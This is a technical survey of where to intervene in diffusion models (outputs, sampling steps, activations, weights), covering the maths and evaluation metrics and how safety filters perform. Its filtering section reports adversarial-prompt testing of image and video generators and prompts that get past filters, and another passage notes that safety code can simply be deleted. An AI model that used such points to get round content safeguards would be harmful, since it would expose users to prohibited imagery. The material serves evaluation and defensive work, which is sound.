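# Where and how to intervene in a diffusion model: outputs, denoising steps, internal representations and weights compared

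## How a diffusion model generates and where it can be changed

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images, video, sound or text by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image all work this way. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the idea in 2015, and interest grew quickly after Ho and colleagues published their version, the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), in 2020.

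People often need a diffusion model to produce something different from its default output, such as an image with the number of cats the prompt asks for, or one without nudity. They can act on the finished output, the denoising run, the values inside the network while it computes, or the network's weights, which are the numbers learned in training. How the model generates determines who can reach each of these places.

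### Adding noise and removing it

Training starts with the easy direction. Take a clean training image $x_0$, draw a second "image" $\epsilon$ of pure random noise, and mix the two. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, use the plainest mixture, a straight line between image and noise:

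$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the noise level, from 0 for the clean image to 1 for pure noise. Older models mix the image and noise in other proportions, $\alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$, but *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that every such mixture is the straight-line one with the time relabelled and the values rescaled. The straight line is therefore enough to explain the rest. Papers differ on the direction of time. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) uses $t=0$ for noise and $t=1$ for the clean image, so its formulas look inverted next to those of Stable Diffusion 3.

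The network receives the noisy state $x_t$, the noise level and usually a prompt, and training adjusts its weights so that it recovers what went into the mixture. Its output can be the noise $\epsilon$, the clean image $x_0$, or the velocity $v = \epsilon - x_0$, which is the direction from the image to the noise. A network that predicts noise estimates all of the noise in the current state, as *Generative Models* (2026) points out, and not merely the portion that the latest step added. One can therefore subtract the whole of it at any point in a run and get an estimate of the finished image. This is the clean estimate. For a network that outputs velocity it is

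$$\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,\hat{v}$$

and for a network that outputs noise it is

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - t\,\hat{\epsilon}}{1-t}.$$

Suppose one value in a clean image is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and the noise level is 0.75. The mixture is then 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1, and the true velocity is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. A perfect velocity prediction recovers the clean value, −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8. If the network instead predicts a velocity of −1.1, an error of 0.1, the clean estimate is 0.725, which is off by 0.075. The same error in a network that predicts noise, −0.3 instead of −0.4, gives a clean estimate of 0.5, which is off by 0.3.

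Lee and Lee derive a general rule for how errors in a model's output affect the clean estimate. With time running in the same direction as in Stable Diffusion 3, a velocity error is multiplied by $t$ and a noise error by $t/(1-t)$, which grows without limit as the state approaches pure noise. Lai and colleagues give exact conversions between the outputs, but a method that inspects the clean estimate early in a run still gets a less accurate estimate from a noise-predicting model.

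Because training minimises squared error, even a perfect network would predict the average of all clean images that could have led to the current noisy state, rather than the finished image. Near pure noise, these include almost any image that fits the prompt, so their average is a blur. As the noise level falls, fewer images remain possible and the prediction sharpens, generally in broad layout before fine detail.

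To generate, the sampler draws a state of pure noise, asks the network for a velocity, and moves a short way against it. Going from noise level $t$ to a lower level $s$, the update is

$$x_s = x_t + (s-t)\,\hat{v} = (1-s)\,\hat{x}_0 + s\,\hat{\epsilon}.$$

The left-hand form is the Euler method, which follows a curve in short straight pieces. *Image Generation Models* (2026) gives it as the basic sampling procedure for models of this type. The right-hand form describes the same step as splitting the state into an estimated clean image and estimated noise, then mixing them again with a little less noise. It shows how someone can steer a run, because any change to the clean estimate at one step directly changes the next state.

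The Euler sampler is deterministic, so the same starting noise and prompt give the same image. Other samplers add fresh noise at every step. Lai and colleagues show that if the network's predictions are exact, a family of samplers, from fully deterministic to very noisy, gives the same distribution of states at each noise level. Individual images still differ, and reproducing a run from a noisy sampler requires the later random draws as well as the starting noise. Here, "seed" refers to both.

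### One prompt through a text-to-image system

Lens, a text-to-image model with 3.8 billion parameters, is a good example because *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) describes every stage of it. Suppose a user types "a red bicycle against a yellow wall".

A language model, GPT-5.5 by default, first expands the request into a longer description. Lens was trained on captions averaging about 109 words, so this step brings short requests closer to its training data. The longer prompt then goes to the text encoder, a network that turns each token (roughly a word or part of one) into a vector of numbers. Lens uses GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model with 20 billion parameters, as its encoder and doesn't generate any text with it at this stage. The system reads the internal values of four of GPT-OSS's 24 layers, joins them, and passes them through one linear layer that fits them to the width of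 the image network. The resulting vectors are the text embeddings. Earlier systems used much smaller encoders. Stable Diffusion 1.x has one text encoder from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, and Stable Diffusion XL has two, according to *Controllable Generation with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024).

Like most text-to-image models since Stable Diffusion, Lens denoises a compressed image rather than pixels, and a separate network, the autoencoder, translates between the two. Cao and colleagues list a compression factor of 8 along each side for Stable Diffusion 1.x. With four channels, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432 colour values, a forty-eighth as many. Compression saves computation, and it also seems to be what lets noise prediction work at all with transformers. In an experiment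 cited by Lee and Lee, Li and He trained the same transformer directly on pixels to predict different outputs. They measured the gap between generated and real images by Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better. The model scored 372.38 when it predicted the noise and 8.62 when it predicted the clean image.

The denoising network now takes the random compressed image, the noise level and the text embeddings, and returns a velocity. In Lens, the network has 48 blocks, and the sampler runs all of them at each of 20 steps, with the same weights but a slightly cleaner image each time. An intervention inside the network must therefore specify both a block and a step, which gives 960 combinations even before choosing a part of the block. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for inspecting and editing text-to-image models, likewise describes the range of possible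 interventions as much larger than in a language model.

After the last step, the decoder half of the autoencoder turns the compressed image into pixels. The whole process takes 3.15 seconds for a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image on one NVIDIA H100 processor. A second version, Lens-Turbo, trained to imitate the first in 4 steps, takes 0.84 seconds.

### U-Nets, transformers and how the text gets in

Most denoising networks in the literature are either U-Nets or diffusion transformers. The U-Net, the older design, shrinks the image in stages to a small, abstract summary (the bottleneck) and then enlarges it again. Shortcuts between stages of equal size carry fine detail across. The diffusion transformer cuts the compressed image into small patches, uses each patch as a token, much as a language model uses a piece of a word, and passes the tokens through a stack of identical blocks. In Lens, a 512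 by 512 pixel image becomes 1,024 tokens. Stable Diffusion 1.x, 2.x and XL are U-Nets, and version 3 is a transformer (*Redirecting the Flow*, 2026).

They also tend to take in the prompt differently. Stable Diffusion's U-Nets use cross-attention. Each position in the image produces a query vector, each text token produces a key vector and a value vector, and the layer computes

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

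where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. In words: every image position compares its query with all the keys, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and takes in the correspondingly weighted sum of the values. For each text token the weights form a map over the picture. For "bicycle" it is often a rough outline of where the bicycle is going to be, and many editing methods work on these maps.

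With cross-attention, information flows only from the text to the image, and the text embeddings stay the same throughout the run. Esser and colleagues argued that a fixed text representation is not ideal and used joint attention instead. Text tokens and image patches form one sequence, each kind with its own weights, and every token can attend to every other. The text vectors therefore change from block to block, partly in response to the image. An edit to the embeddings reaches every layer of a cross-attention model intact, whereas in a joint-attention model later blocks receive the edit only after earlier ones have transformed it. Stable Diffusion 3 also feeds the prompt in as a single summary vector that, together with the noise level, rescales and shifts the values in every block. Editing only the token embeddings therefore leaves part of the prompt information unchanged.

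These differences affect which models a published result applies to. In *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability*, Lakhani, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 81 studies that try to explain how diffusion models work internally. Their searches ended in March 2025, and the vast majority of the models studied were U-Nets. Newer open models mostly use transformers instead. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) traces FLUX.1, Z-Image and Qwen-Image back to the transformer of Stable Diffusion 3. A method that relies on cross-attention maps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 may have no direct counterpart in these newer models.

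### Classifier-free guidance

A network that merely receives the prompt tends to follow it loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which needs a small preparation in training: now and then, typically for one example in ten, the training code replaces the prompt with an empty one. The same network thereby learns to predict with a prompt and without. At generation time the sampler asks for both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

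$$v = v_{\text{uncond}} + w\,(v_{\text{cond}} - v_{\text{uncond}})$$

Suppose the network predicts 0.2 for one value in the compressed image without the prompt and 0.5 with it. At a guidance weight of $w = 5$, the default in Lens, the sampler uses 0.2 + 5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 1.7, more than three times the prediction with the prompt. At $w = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $w = 1$ the result is the ordinary prediction of 0.5. Above 1, images follow the prompt more closely but are usually less varied, and very large weights can distort them. The same formula applies to networks that predict noise.

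Guidance doubles the number of predictions, so Lens makes 40 over 20 steps. Lens-Turbo runs without guidance, so methods that adjust the guidance weight can't be used on it. It also takes only four steps, which leaves fewer points at which to intervene during denoising.

### Diffusion models that write text

Text needs a different kind of noise from images because there is nothing halfway between two words. A diffusion language model learns from sentences in which some tokens have been replaced by blanks or random tokens, and the noise level is the share of positions replaced. The model still estimates the clean data, but, as *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* (2025) explains, the estimate is now a list of probabilities for each position, one for every token in the vocabulary. Generation can start from a row of blanks. At each step, the network gives its probabilities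 for all positions together, and the sampler fills in some positions and leaves the rest for later. Some samplers also reopen positions they have already filled, whereas ordinary language models write from left to right and do not go back. For interventions, the main difference from images is that one cannot move a word slightly towards another word. One can instead reweight the probabilities or change which positions the sampler fills and when. The internal activations and the weights are still continuous numbers, as they are in an image model.

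### The four levels

The table shows where each intervention acts in this pipeline. An API user sends prompts to someone else's service and gets samples back. A host runs the model on its own machines and controls the code around it. A holder of the weights has the model's files and can alter, save and share them. The host and the holder are often the same party, but a company can also run a sealed copy of someone else's model.

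| Level | What the intervention alters | What stays frozen | When it acts | Who has the access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | The finished sample, or the choice among several | The whole model and the run | After generation | An API user, since finished samples are enough |
| Trajectory | The seed, the intermediate states or the update direction | All weights; activations change only because their input does | Before the first step and between steps | A host that controls the sampling code; an API user only through settings that the provider offers, such as the seed |
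| Representation | Text embeddings, attention or activations | All weights | During a pass through the text encoder or the denoising network | A host that can read and overwrite values inside the network |
| Parameter | Weights of the text encoder, the denoising network or the decoder | Any weights that the editor leaves out | Before generation, and from then on in every run | A holder of the weights, usually with hardware for training |

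Classifier-free guidance belongs to the trajectory level because it combines two outputs of the network without changing anything inside it. Rewriting the prompt is not in the table because it changes the model's input. Anyone can do it, and it is the obvious thing to try first. The Lens team automated it by giving GPT-5.5 summaries of failed images and having it revise the prompt rewriter's instructions.

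The trajectory row covers two kinds of access. To change the seed or copy a promising state, a host needs access only to the sampling loop. Many other methods score the clean estimate and compute which way to move the state to raise the score. This requires running the network backwards to obtain gradients, which Lai and colleagues note can be computationally demanding. If the model works with compressed images, a score that applies to pixels also requires a pass through the decoder at every guided step.

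Access also affects how easily someone can undo a change. Output filters, modified samplers and edits to activations are all implemented in the code around the weights. Someone who downloads only the weights receives none of these changes, and someone who also downloads the code can delete the relevant lines. A change to the weights is included in the downloaded file, although further training may undo it.

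A common way to change a model's weights is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Training keeps the original weight matrix $W$ frozen and fits two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ is 1,000 by 1,000 and the rank is 8, $B$ and $A$ together hold 16,000 numbers, compared with a million in $W$. A LoRA is therefore a small file that users can attach, weaken or remove.

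### Two things called "latent"

Papers on diffusion models use "latent" for different things. Lakhani and colleagues, who also criticize this, separate three spaces: the noisy image in a model that works on pixels, the compressed image in a model like Stable Diffusion, and the activations inside the network. "Latent" commonly refers to the last two, which belong to different levels of intervention. Changing the compressed image during a run is an intervention on the trajectory. Changing activations is an intervention on representations, though many papers describe it as working "in latent space". Prakash and colleagues use the word both for the image that the network is denoising and for the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a few active entries from a large dictionary.

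If a paper doesn't make clear whether it edits the compressed image or the network's activations, one test is whether the image decoder could turn the edited object into a picture, which it can do only for the compressed image. The sampler carries the compressed image from one step to the next, so a single change to it influences the rest of the run. Activations exist only during one pass of the network, and the next pass computes them afresh. A single edit to them lasts only through its effect on that pass's output, so most methods that edit activations repeat the edit at every step where it should act.

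## Stating the goal and measuring the result

"Make the model better at counting" is too vague to test. A testable goal could be to raise the share of images with the right number of animals from 20% to 60%, using 200 prompts that ask for two to six animals and four fixed seeds per prompt, while images for 200 prompts without numbers stay as good as before. One can specify the prompts, seeds, score, target and what should stay the same before choosing a level.

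*Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) formalizes such a specification. An intervention passes if it stays within three limits that the experimenter sets in advance: the remaining distance to the target, the change on unrelated prompts, and the size of the intervention. If $q$ is the desired change and $F$ is the actual change, the remaining distance is $\|q-F\|/\|q\|$. For example, if the desired rise is 40 points and the actual rise is 30, the remaining distance is 0.25. Zhang worked with language models, but the same specification makes sense for images.

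### The tilted distribution

Many goals amount to getting more of the good outputs from what is otherwise the same model. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the unmodified model produces the sample $x$ for a given prompt, and let the reward $r(x)$ be a score for that sample. The tilted distribution is

$$p_{\text{target}}(x) \propto p(x)\,\exp(\lambda\, r(x)),$$

where $\propto$ means that one rescales the right-hand side so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength. At $\lambda=0$ the model is unchanged, and each additional unit of reward multiplies a sample's relative probability by $e^\lambda$.

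Suppose a model draws the right number of cats in 20% of its images, and the reward is 1 for a correct image and 0 for a wrong one. At $\lambda=2$ the share of correct images rises to 65%, and at $\lambda=5$ to 97%. The correct images keep their probabilities relative to one another, so the tilt doesn't favour any particular kind of cat. It also can't produce an image the original model would never produce, because it only multiplies the original probabilities. The value of $\lambda$ means little without the scale of the reward, because multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\lambda$ by ten.

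Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, include a short proof of where the formula comes from. Among all distributions $\rho$, the tilted one maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[r(x)] - \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,p).$$

The KL divergence measures how far $\rho$ has moved from the original model, and $1/\lambda$ sets how heavily the objective penalises that movement. To find the best $\rho$, let $f(x)=\rho(x)/p(x)$. The objective becomes an average of $f(\lambda r-\log f)/\lambda$ over the original model's samples, and maximising it for each $x$, with the probabilities still adding up to 1, gives $f\propto e^{\lambda r}$. As $\lambda$ grows, the penalty shrinks towards zero and $\rho$ concentrates on the samples with the highest reward. If there is a single best sample, the distribution collapses to it, as Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) point out in *A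 General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*.

Methods at different levels approximate this target. The simplest is to generate several samples and resample them with weights $\exp(\lambda r)$. Best-of-n keeps only the sample with the highest reward. For the cats, best-of-five gives a correct image 67% of the time, and because it treats all correct images alike, its output distribution is exactly the tilted one with $\lambda\approx 2.1$. With a graded reward, best-of-n only approximates a tilt.

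Guidance has to act before there is a finished sample to score. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) gives the standard solution, which is to move the noisy state at each step in the direction that most increases the logarithm of the expected value of $\exp(\lambda r)$ over the finished samples that could follow from it. This expected value usually takes too much computation to calculate exactly, so methods estimate it from one or a few predicted finished samples. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) treats conditioning on a prompt as a tilt with $\lambda=1$, where the reward is the log-probability of the prompt given the image. Classifier-free guidance estimates the correction this tilt requires without a separate classifier.

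The estimate from a single predicted ending can be very inaccurate. Dandapanthula and Boffi solved a simple case exactly, with normally distributed data of variance $\sigma^2$ and a reward that falls with the squared distance from a chosen point. The true tilt divides the variance by $1+2\lambda\sigma^2$, while guidance multiplies it by $e^{-2\lambda\sigma^2}$. When $\lambda\sigma^2=1$, a third of the variance should remain, but guidance leaves about a seventh. In another example, the data form two equal, well-separated clusters, and the reward is constant within each cluster but higher in one. Because the reward has no slope within either cluster, guidance reaches the better one only half the time, however large the difference in reward. Best-of-four reaches it 94% of the time.

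Particle methods carry several runs forward and copy the promising ones. Singhal and colleagues score each run at every step and require that the scores multiply to $\exp(\lambda r)$ by the end, which makes the tilted distribution the target. With few particles, the result is an approximation. Reward training changes the weights instead. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the tilted distribution as its optimum. Without the penalty, the optimum is the collapsed distribution. In practice, training stops well before reaching that optimum, and the difference in reward with and without the penalty can be modest. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) evaluated two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore, a learned score of human preference.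 The version with the penalty gained 1.56 points and the one without it gained 1.69.

### Goals that do not fit

A tilt with finite $\lambda$ can make an unwanted output rarer, but it can't guarantee that the output never appears. If a model produces nudity in 1% of images, and the reward is −1 for those images and 0 for all others, then $\lambda=5$ still leaves about 70 such images per million. Removing them all requires an infinite penalty and a detector that never misses one. Testing can't prove that none remain either, because zero failures in 1,000 independent samples is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

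Other goals concern the whole collection of outputs. Suppose a company wants half of its images of "a doctor" to show women. No single image is wrong, so a per-image reward has nothing to penalise. Rewarding images of women could bring the share to half, but $\lambda$ would have to be tuned for each prompt. *A Mean-Field Framework for Inference-Time Distributional Control of Diffusion Models* (Howard and Nüsken, 2026) instead defines a reward $\mathcal{R}(\mu)$ for the entire distribution $\mu$ and maximises $\mathcal{R}(\mu)-\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,p)$. The reward can measure variety, balance between types of output, or agreement with population data. The solution is again an exponential tilt, but each sample's weight depends on the other samples, so the sampler has to generate them together. The experiments used low-dimensional problems and protein shapes, so they don't show how well the method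 works for images.

The tilted distribution also describes only the model's outputs. A sampler and a fine-tuned model could produce the same distribution and still differ in how much compute they need, how well people understand them, and how easy the change is to undo.

### Measuring the five criteria

| Criterion | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Controllability | The effect at several strengths, in both directions where that makes sense; the output after removing the intervention; the change on unrelated prompts |
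| Interpretability | Whether one can name what changed, and how often a prediction made in advance comes true on new prompts |
| Persistence | The share of the effect that remains with new prompts, seeds and samplers, after further training, and after release of the weights |
| Cost | One-time computation and data; added time and memory for each delivered sample |
| Failure correction | The share of original failures that are now right, and the share of original successes that are now wrong |

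Zhang's six-axis protocol is the most detailed proposal for measuring controllability. It measures how close an intervention gets to its target, whether the opposite intervention restores the old behaviour, and whether the effect grows steadily with strength. It also measures whether adjusting the strength alone is enough to reach several targets, how much unrelated outputs change, and whether the intervention works on new prompts.

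An intervention can have one of these properties and lack another. In Zhang's tests of refusal on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, the effect grew with every increase in strength in all 48 curves, but the opposite intervention never restored the original behaviour. On multiple-choice questions with Qwen3-4B, keeping the chosen locations in the network and refitting the strengths to new questions recovered about 99% of the desired change in the humanities, while reusing the whole intervention unchanged recovered 2%. Reporting only the refitted result would make the method look far more reusable than it is.

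*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for comparing activation steering with fine-tuning and prompting in language models: reliability, generalisation, specificity, compute efficiency, data efficiency, composability, usability and reversibility. It rates methods using published results, not a common experiment, and describes the ratings as indicative. It counts a change as reversible if it can be removed without lasting side effects, whereas Zhang's test applies the change backwards. An activation edit can meet this criterion and fail Zhang's test, because deleting the code that adds the vector restores the original model even if subtracting the vector gives nonsense. Neither proposal tests whether a change survives further training or deliberate attempts to remove it.

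Interpretability requires predictions that could turn out to be wrong. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) increased features inside language models and checked whether the labelled topic appeared in the text. One feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes responded to beans instead, and increasing it only sometimes produced more mentions of coffee, so the label was plausible but a poor guide to the intervention's effect.

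Fitting steering vectors saves time over best-of-four only if enough images are generated. Meral and colleagues needed up to 17 hours on an H100 processor per image model to prepare and fit the vectors, which then add almost no time to each image. Best-of-four needs no preparation but generates three extra images for each one delivered. If each image takes 3.15 seconds, as with Lens, 17 hours of fitting would be recovered after about 6,500 delivered images. This estimate assumes that both methods work equally well and ignores the time needed for scoring.

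To measure failure correction, one should run the original and changed models on the same prompts and seeds, then count the images that went from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The average success rate is the same whether a change fixes 15 images out of 100 and breaks 10, or fixes 5 and breaks none. One also needs to know how many failures a new seed alone would fix. Meral and colleagues selected prompts on which the unmodified model had failed with three seeds. With a fourth seed it succeeded on 14.9% of them, so a method that only changes the seed would appear to correct about one failure in seven.

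### What the common scores miss

| Instrument | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Automatic detectors check short prompts for the right objects, counts, colours and positions | Beauty, style, long prompts, and whatever the detectors misread |
| Text-rendering accuracy | Text-recognition software compares the words in the image with those in the prompt | Everything except the words |
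| PickScore, HPS, ImageReward | Networks trained on human judgements of images estimate how much people would like a new one | Variety, and often small errors in an attractive image |
| CLIP score | Compares CLIP's vectors for the image and the prompt | Often counts, positions, and which colour belongs to which object |
| FID | Compares feature statistics of a generated set with those of a reference set | Whether any particular image follows its prompt; small sets give unreliable values |
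| UnlearnCanvas accuracies | Classifiers check whether an erased style or object is gone and others remain | Why the classifier no longer recognises the erased concept |

UnlearnCanvas is a benchmark for concept erasure with 50 styles and 20 objects. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) describes its three main measures. Unlearning accuracy is the share of images generated from prompts for the erased concept that a classifier does not recognize as that concept. In-domain retain accuracy is the share of images of other concepts of the same kind that the classifier labels correctly, such as images of other objects after "horse" is erased. Cross-domain retain accuracy is the same measure for concepts of the other kind, which in this example are styles.

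Unlearning accuracy is 100% if every request for a horse returns grey static and the classifier labels the static a dog. The retain accuracies can stay high too, because other prompts may still work. Cassano and colleagues therefore also used a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, to count images with visible artefacts, which feature steering can cause. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports FID alongside the accuracies. FID can reveal widespread damage, but it summarises a whole set of images, so a few ruined ones may barely affect it. A stricter test would count an erasure as successful only if the horse is gone and the rest of the requested scene remains.

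Rewards fail in a similar way. When Dandapanthula and Boffi guided FLUX.1-dev with a reward for blueness, the fox lost its orange fur. When they rewarded brightness in one part of the frame, guidance removed the welder standing there. Learned rewards have the same problem. With ImageReward, a prompt for a split scene of a miner above and below ground produced a single dramatic scene. The optimised score alone would not have shown any of these losses.

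It helps to judge the result with a different score from the one that guided the intervention. Singhal and colleagues steered with ImageReward and tested prompt-following on GenEval. Using one preference score to check another is a weaker test, since both are based on human judgements of images and may share the same biases. Per-image scores can't detect a loss of variety, because twenty copies of one good image score as well as twenty different good images. Detecting it requires generating images from several seeds per prompt and measuring how much they differ. This is especially important after reward training, for which Meral and colleagues cite reports of changes in colour saturation and diversity.

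### Comparing methods at equal strength

A strength of 2 in one method isn't directly comparable to a strength of 2 in another. Bhalla and colleagues therefore measured how far each intervention moved the activation $x$ relative to its original length, $\|\hat{x}'-x\|/\|x\|$, where $\hat{x}'$ is the edited activation. They then compared success at equal distances and, separately, the coherence of the text at equal success rates.

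Meral and colleagues built two sets of steering vectors to reproduce the effect of PickScore training in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One set was the average change in activations, and the other was fitted to the trained model's velocity predictions. The averaged vectors gained 0.952 points and the fitted ones 1.416. Scaling the averaged vectors to the same length as the fitted ones raised their gain to 1.231, so about 60% of the fitted vectors' apparent advantage came from their greater strength.

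Methods at all four levels can be compared by their finished samples. Activation distance doesn't work for this, because an output filter doesn't touch the activations and a weight change can affect every layer. One can run each method at several strengths and plot the share of failures corrected against the damage to images that were already right. Methods can then be compared at equal damage, along with the resources each one needs. The plot should also include a better prompt. In Bhalla and colleagues' tests on instruction-tuned language models, asking for the topic in the prompt gave a better balance of success and coherence than any of the internal interventions.

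## Filtering, selecting and repairing finished outputs

Someone with a finished sample can block it, generate others and keep the best one, or redraw the part that is wrong. These methods don't require access to the network's internals. They depend on how reliably a person or a program can recognise a bad sample, and selection also depends on how often the model produces a good one.

### Filtering

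An output filter is usually a classifier that scores the finished image, for example by estimating the probability that it shows nudity. The operator sets a threshold and blocks every image that scores above it. Lowering the threshold lets fewer unwanted images through but blocks more harmless ones. The filter in early releases of Stable Diffusion compared an image's CLIP vector with stored vectors for unwanted concepts and returned a black image if any were too similar.

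Which images a classifier flags depends on its categories as well as its threshold. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free classifier that returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm. It checks images for sexual content, violence and self-harm, but checks for hate and harassment only in text, so no threshold will make it flag an image as hateful.

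A vision-language model can instead check the image against a written policy, so the operator can change the rules without training a new classifier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does this for text. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* warns that a dedicated classifier may still do better on complex risks, and that reasoning about every item takes a lot of time and computation. OpenAI therefore runs smaller, faster classifiers first to select the content that needs the slower check.

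OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) shows how a cautious threshold leads to false alarms. One classifier checks whether uploaded photographs show a child, and OpenAI tuned it to label ambiguous cases as children. On a test set with 1,113 photorealistic images of children, it found 97% of them and missed about 33. Only 80% of the images it labelled as children showed one, so there were roughly 270 false alarms. A filter on outputs involves the same trade-off between missed images and false alarms. GPT-4o's image generator is autoregressive rather than a diffusion model, but that makes little difference to a filter that receives only the picture.

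OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) gives both error rates for a video generator. OpenAI gave adversarial prompts to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, then ran its filters on the resulting videos' frames, captions and audio transcripts.

| Category | Violating videos missed | Harmless videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual content, no real person's likeness | 3.96% | 3.80% |
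| Nudity and sexual content, with a likeness | 1.60% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 0.30% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 4.90% | 3.00% |
| Political persuasion | 4.48% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.18% | 0.89% |

When violations are rare, most of the videos a filter blocks can be harmless, even at these error rates. Suppose one video in 1,000 contains prohibited nudity and the filter has the error rates in the first row. Out of a million videos, it would block 960 of the 1,000 violations and about 38,000 harmless videos (3.8% of the other 999,000), or nearly 40 harmless videos for each violation blocked. Ordinary traffic is probably easier to classify than videos from adversarial testing. On prompts meant to reflect real use, GPT-4o's prompt and output filters wrongly blocked only 0.4% of permitted requests. At that rate, the video filter would block about four harmless videos for each violation.

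A filter's detection rate also depends on the generator it is attached to. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), an automated grader marked 685 of 3,112 images from adversarial prompts as violations. The image filter caught 87.3% of them, and adding a prompt filter raised the total to 96.1%. In thinking mode, where the system reasons before it generates an image, the image filter caught 76.9% of violations and the two filters together caught 87.5%. The share of safe outcomes was still almost the same, at 99.2% with thinking and 99.1% without, because the thinking model had been trained to turn bad requests into harmless pictures and produced far fewer violations. The remaining violations seem to have been harder to detect. The grader is also a model, so violations that both it and the filters fail to detect don't count as misses.

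Detection rates differ widely between kinds of content. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports results on adversarial prompts for Sunburst, one of the two new models. For sexual content, the safeguards blocked 89.1% of prompts and let unsafe images through on 0.52%, so they stopped about 99% of the unsafe cases. For criminal wrongdoing, they blocked 10.2% and let unsafe images through on 2.86%, so they stopped about 78%. Overall, Sunburst showed users unsafe images on 1.09% of prompts, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0 on the same prompts, but the difference isn't statistically significant. OpenAI doesn't report how often the new models' safeguards block harmless images, so readers can't tell whether they block more permitted requests.

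Filtering doesn't change the generator, so it can still produce harmful images when the filter fails. *A Safety Report* tested two commercial image generators and rated 52% of responses from Nano Banana Pro and 40% of those from Seedream 4.5 as safe. Nano Banana Pro often changed a risky prompt into a milder one. Seedream relied on blocking, and when a request got past its filters, the images tended to be highly toxic or disturbing.

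### Selecting from several samples

Let $p$ be the probability that one image for a given prompt is correct. If every image starts from a fresh seed, all $n$ of them are wrong with probability $(1-p)^n$. At least one is therefore correct with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each image has a probability $p=0.15$ of being correct, best-of-n with a perfect scorer succeeds 48% of the time with 4 images and 93% with 16. A perfect scorer picks a correct image whenever there is one.

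The formula applies to a single prompt, and using an average $p$ across prompts overestimates the success rate. Suppose $p=0.30$ for half of the prompts and $p=0$ for the other half, so the average is 0.15. With 16 images per prompt, at least one image succeeds almost every time in the first half and never in the second. The overall success rate is therefore about 50%, and even a thousand images per prompt would not raise it above that.

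In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 398 prompts in the style of GenEval, counting an image as correct if two automatic judges both passed it. Single images were correct 41.2% of the time. If every prompt had that success rate, a set of 16 images would include a correct one for 99.98% of prompts, but it did for only 75.6%.

Prompts that specify a position, such as one object to the left of another, were especially difficult. People who looked through eight images per prompt found a correct one for 51.9% of these prompts. A version of the model trained by reinforcement learning with GenEval as the reward got 92.4% of them right with a single image. On prompts that didn't specify a position, choosing among three images from the original model was enough to match the trained one.

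It is hard to tell a small $p$ from zero. Bhatnagar identified 20 prompts that the trained model solved but the original model failed in 128 attempts. With 1,024 attempts, the original model solved ten. For the other ten, including "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza", he found no correct image. The original model's success rates on those prompts may not be exactly zero, but anyone is unlikely to generate more than a thousand images for one prompt.

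### When the scorer makes mistakes

Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *Is It the Agent or the Retry?*, analysed a variant of best-of-n that stops at the first image the scorer accepts. Suppose the scorer accepts a fraction $\tau_1$ of correct images and a fraction $\tau_0$ of wrong ones. Each attempt then yields an accepted correct image with probability $a=p\tau_1$ and an accepted wrong image with probability $b=(1-p)\tau_0$. With unlimited attempts, the scorer eventually accepts something, and the odds that it is correct are

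$$\frac{a}{b}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\tau_1}{\tau_0}.$$

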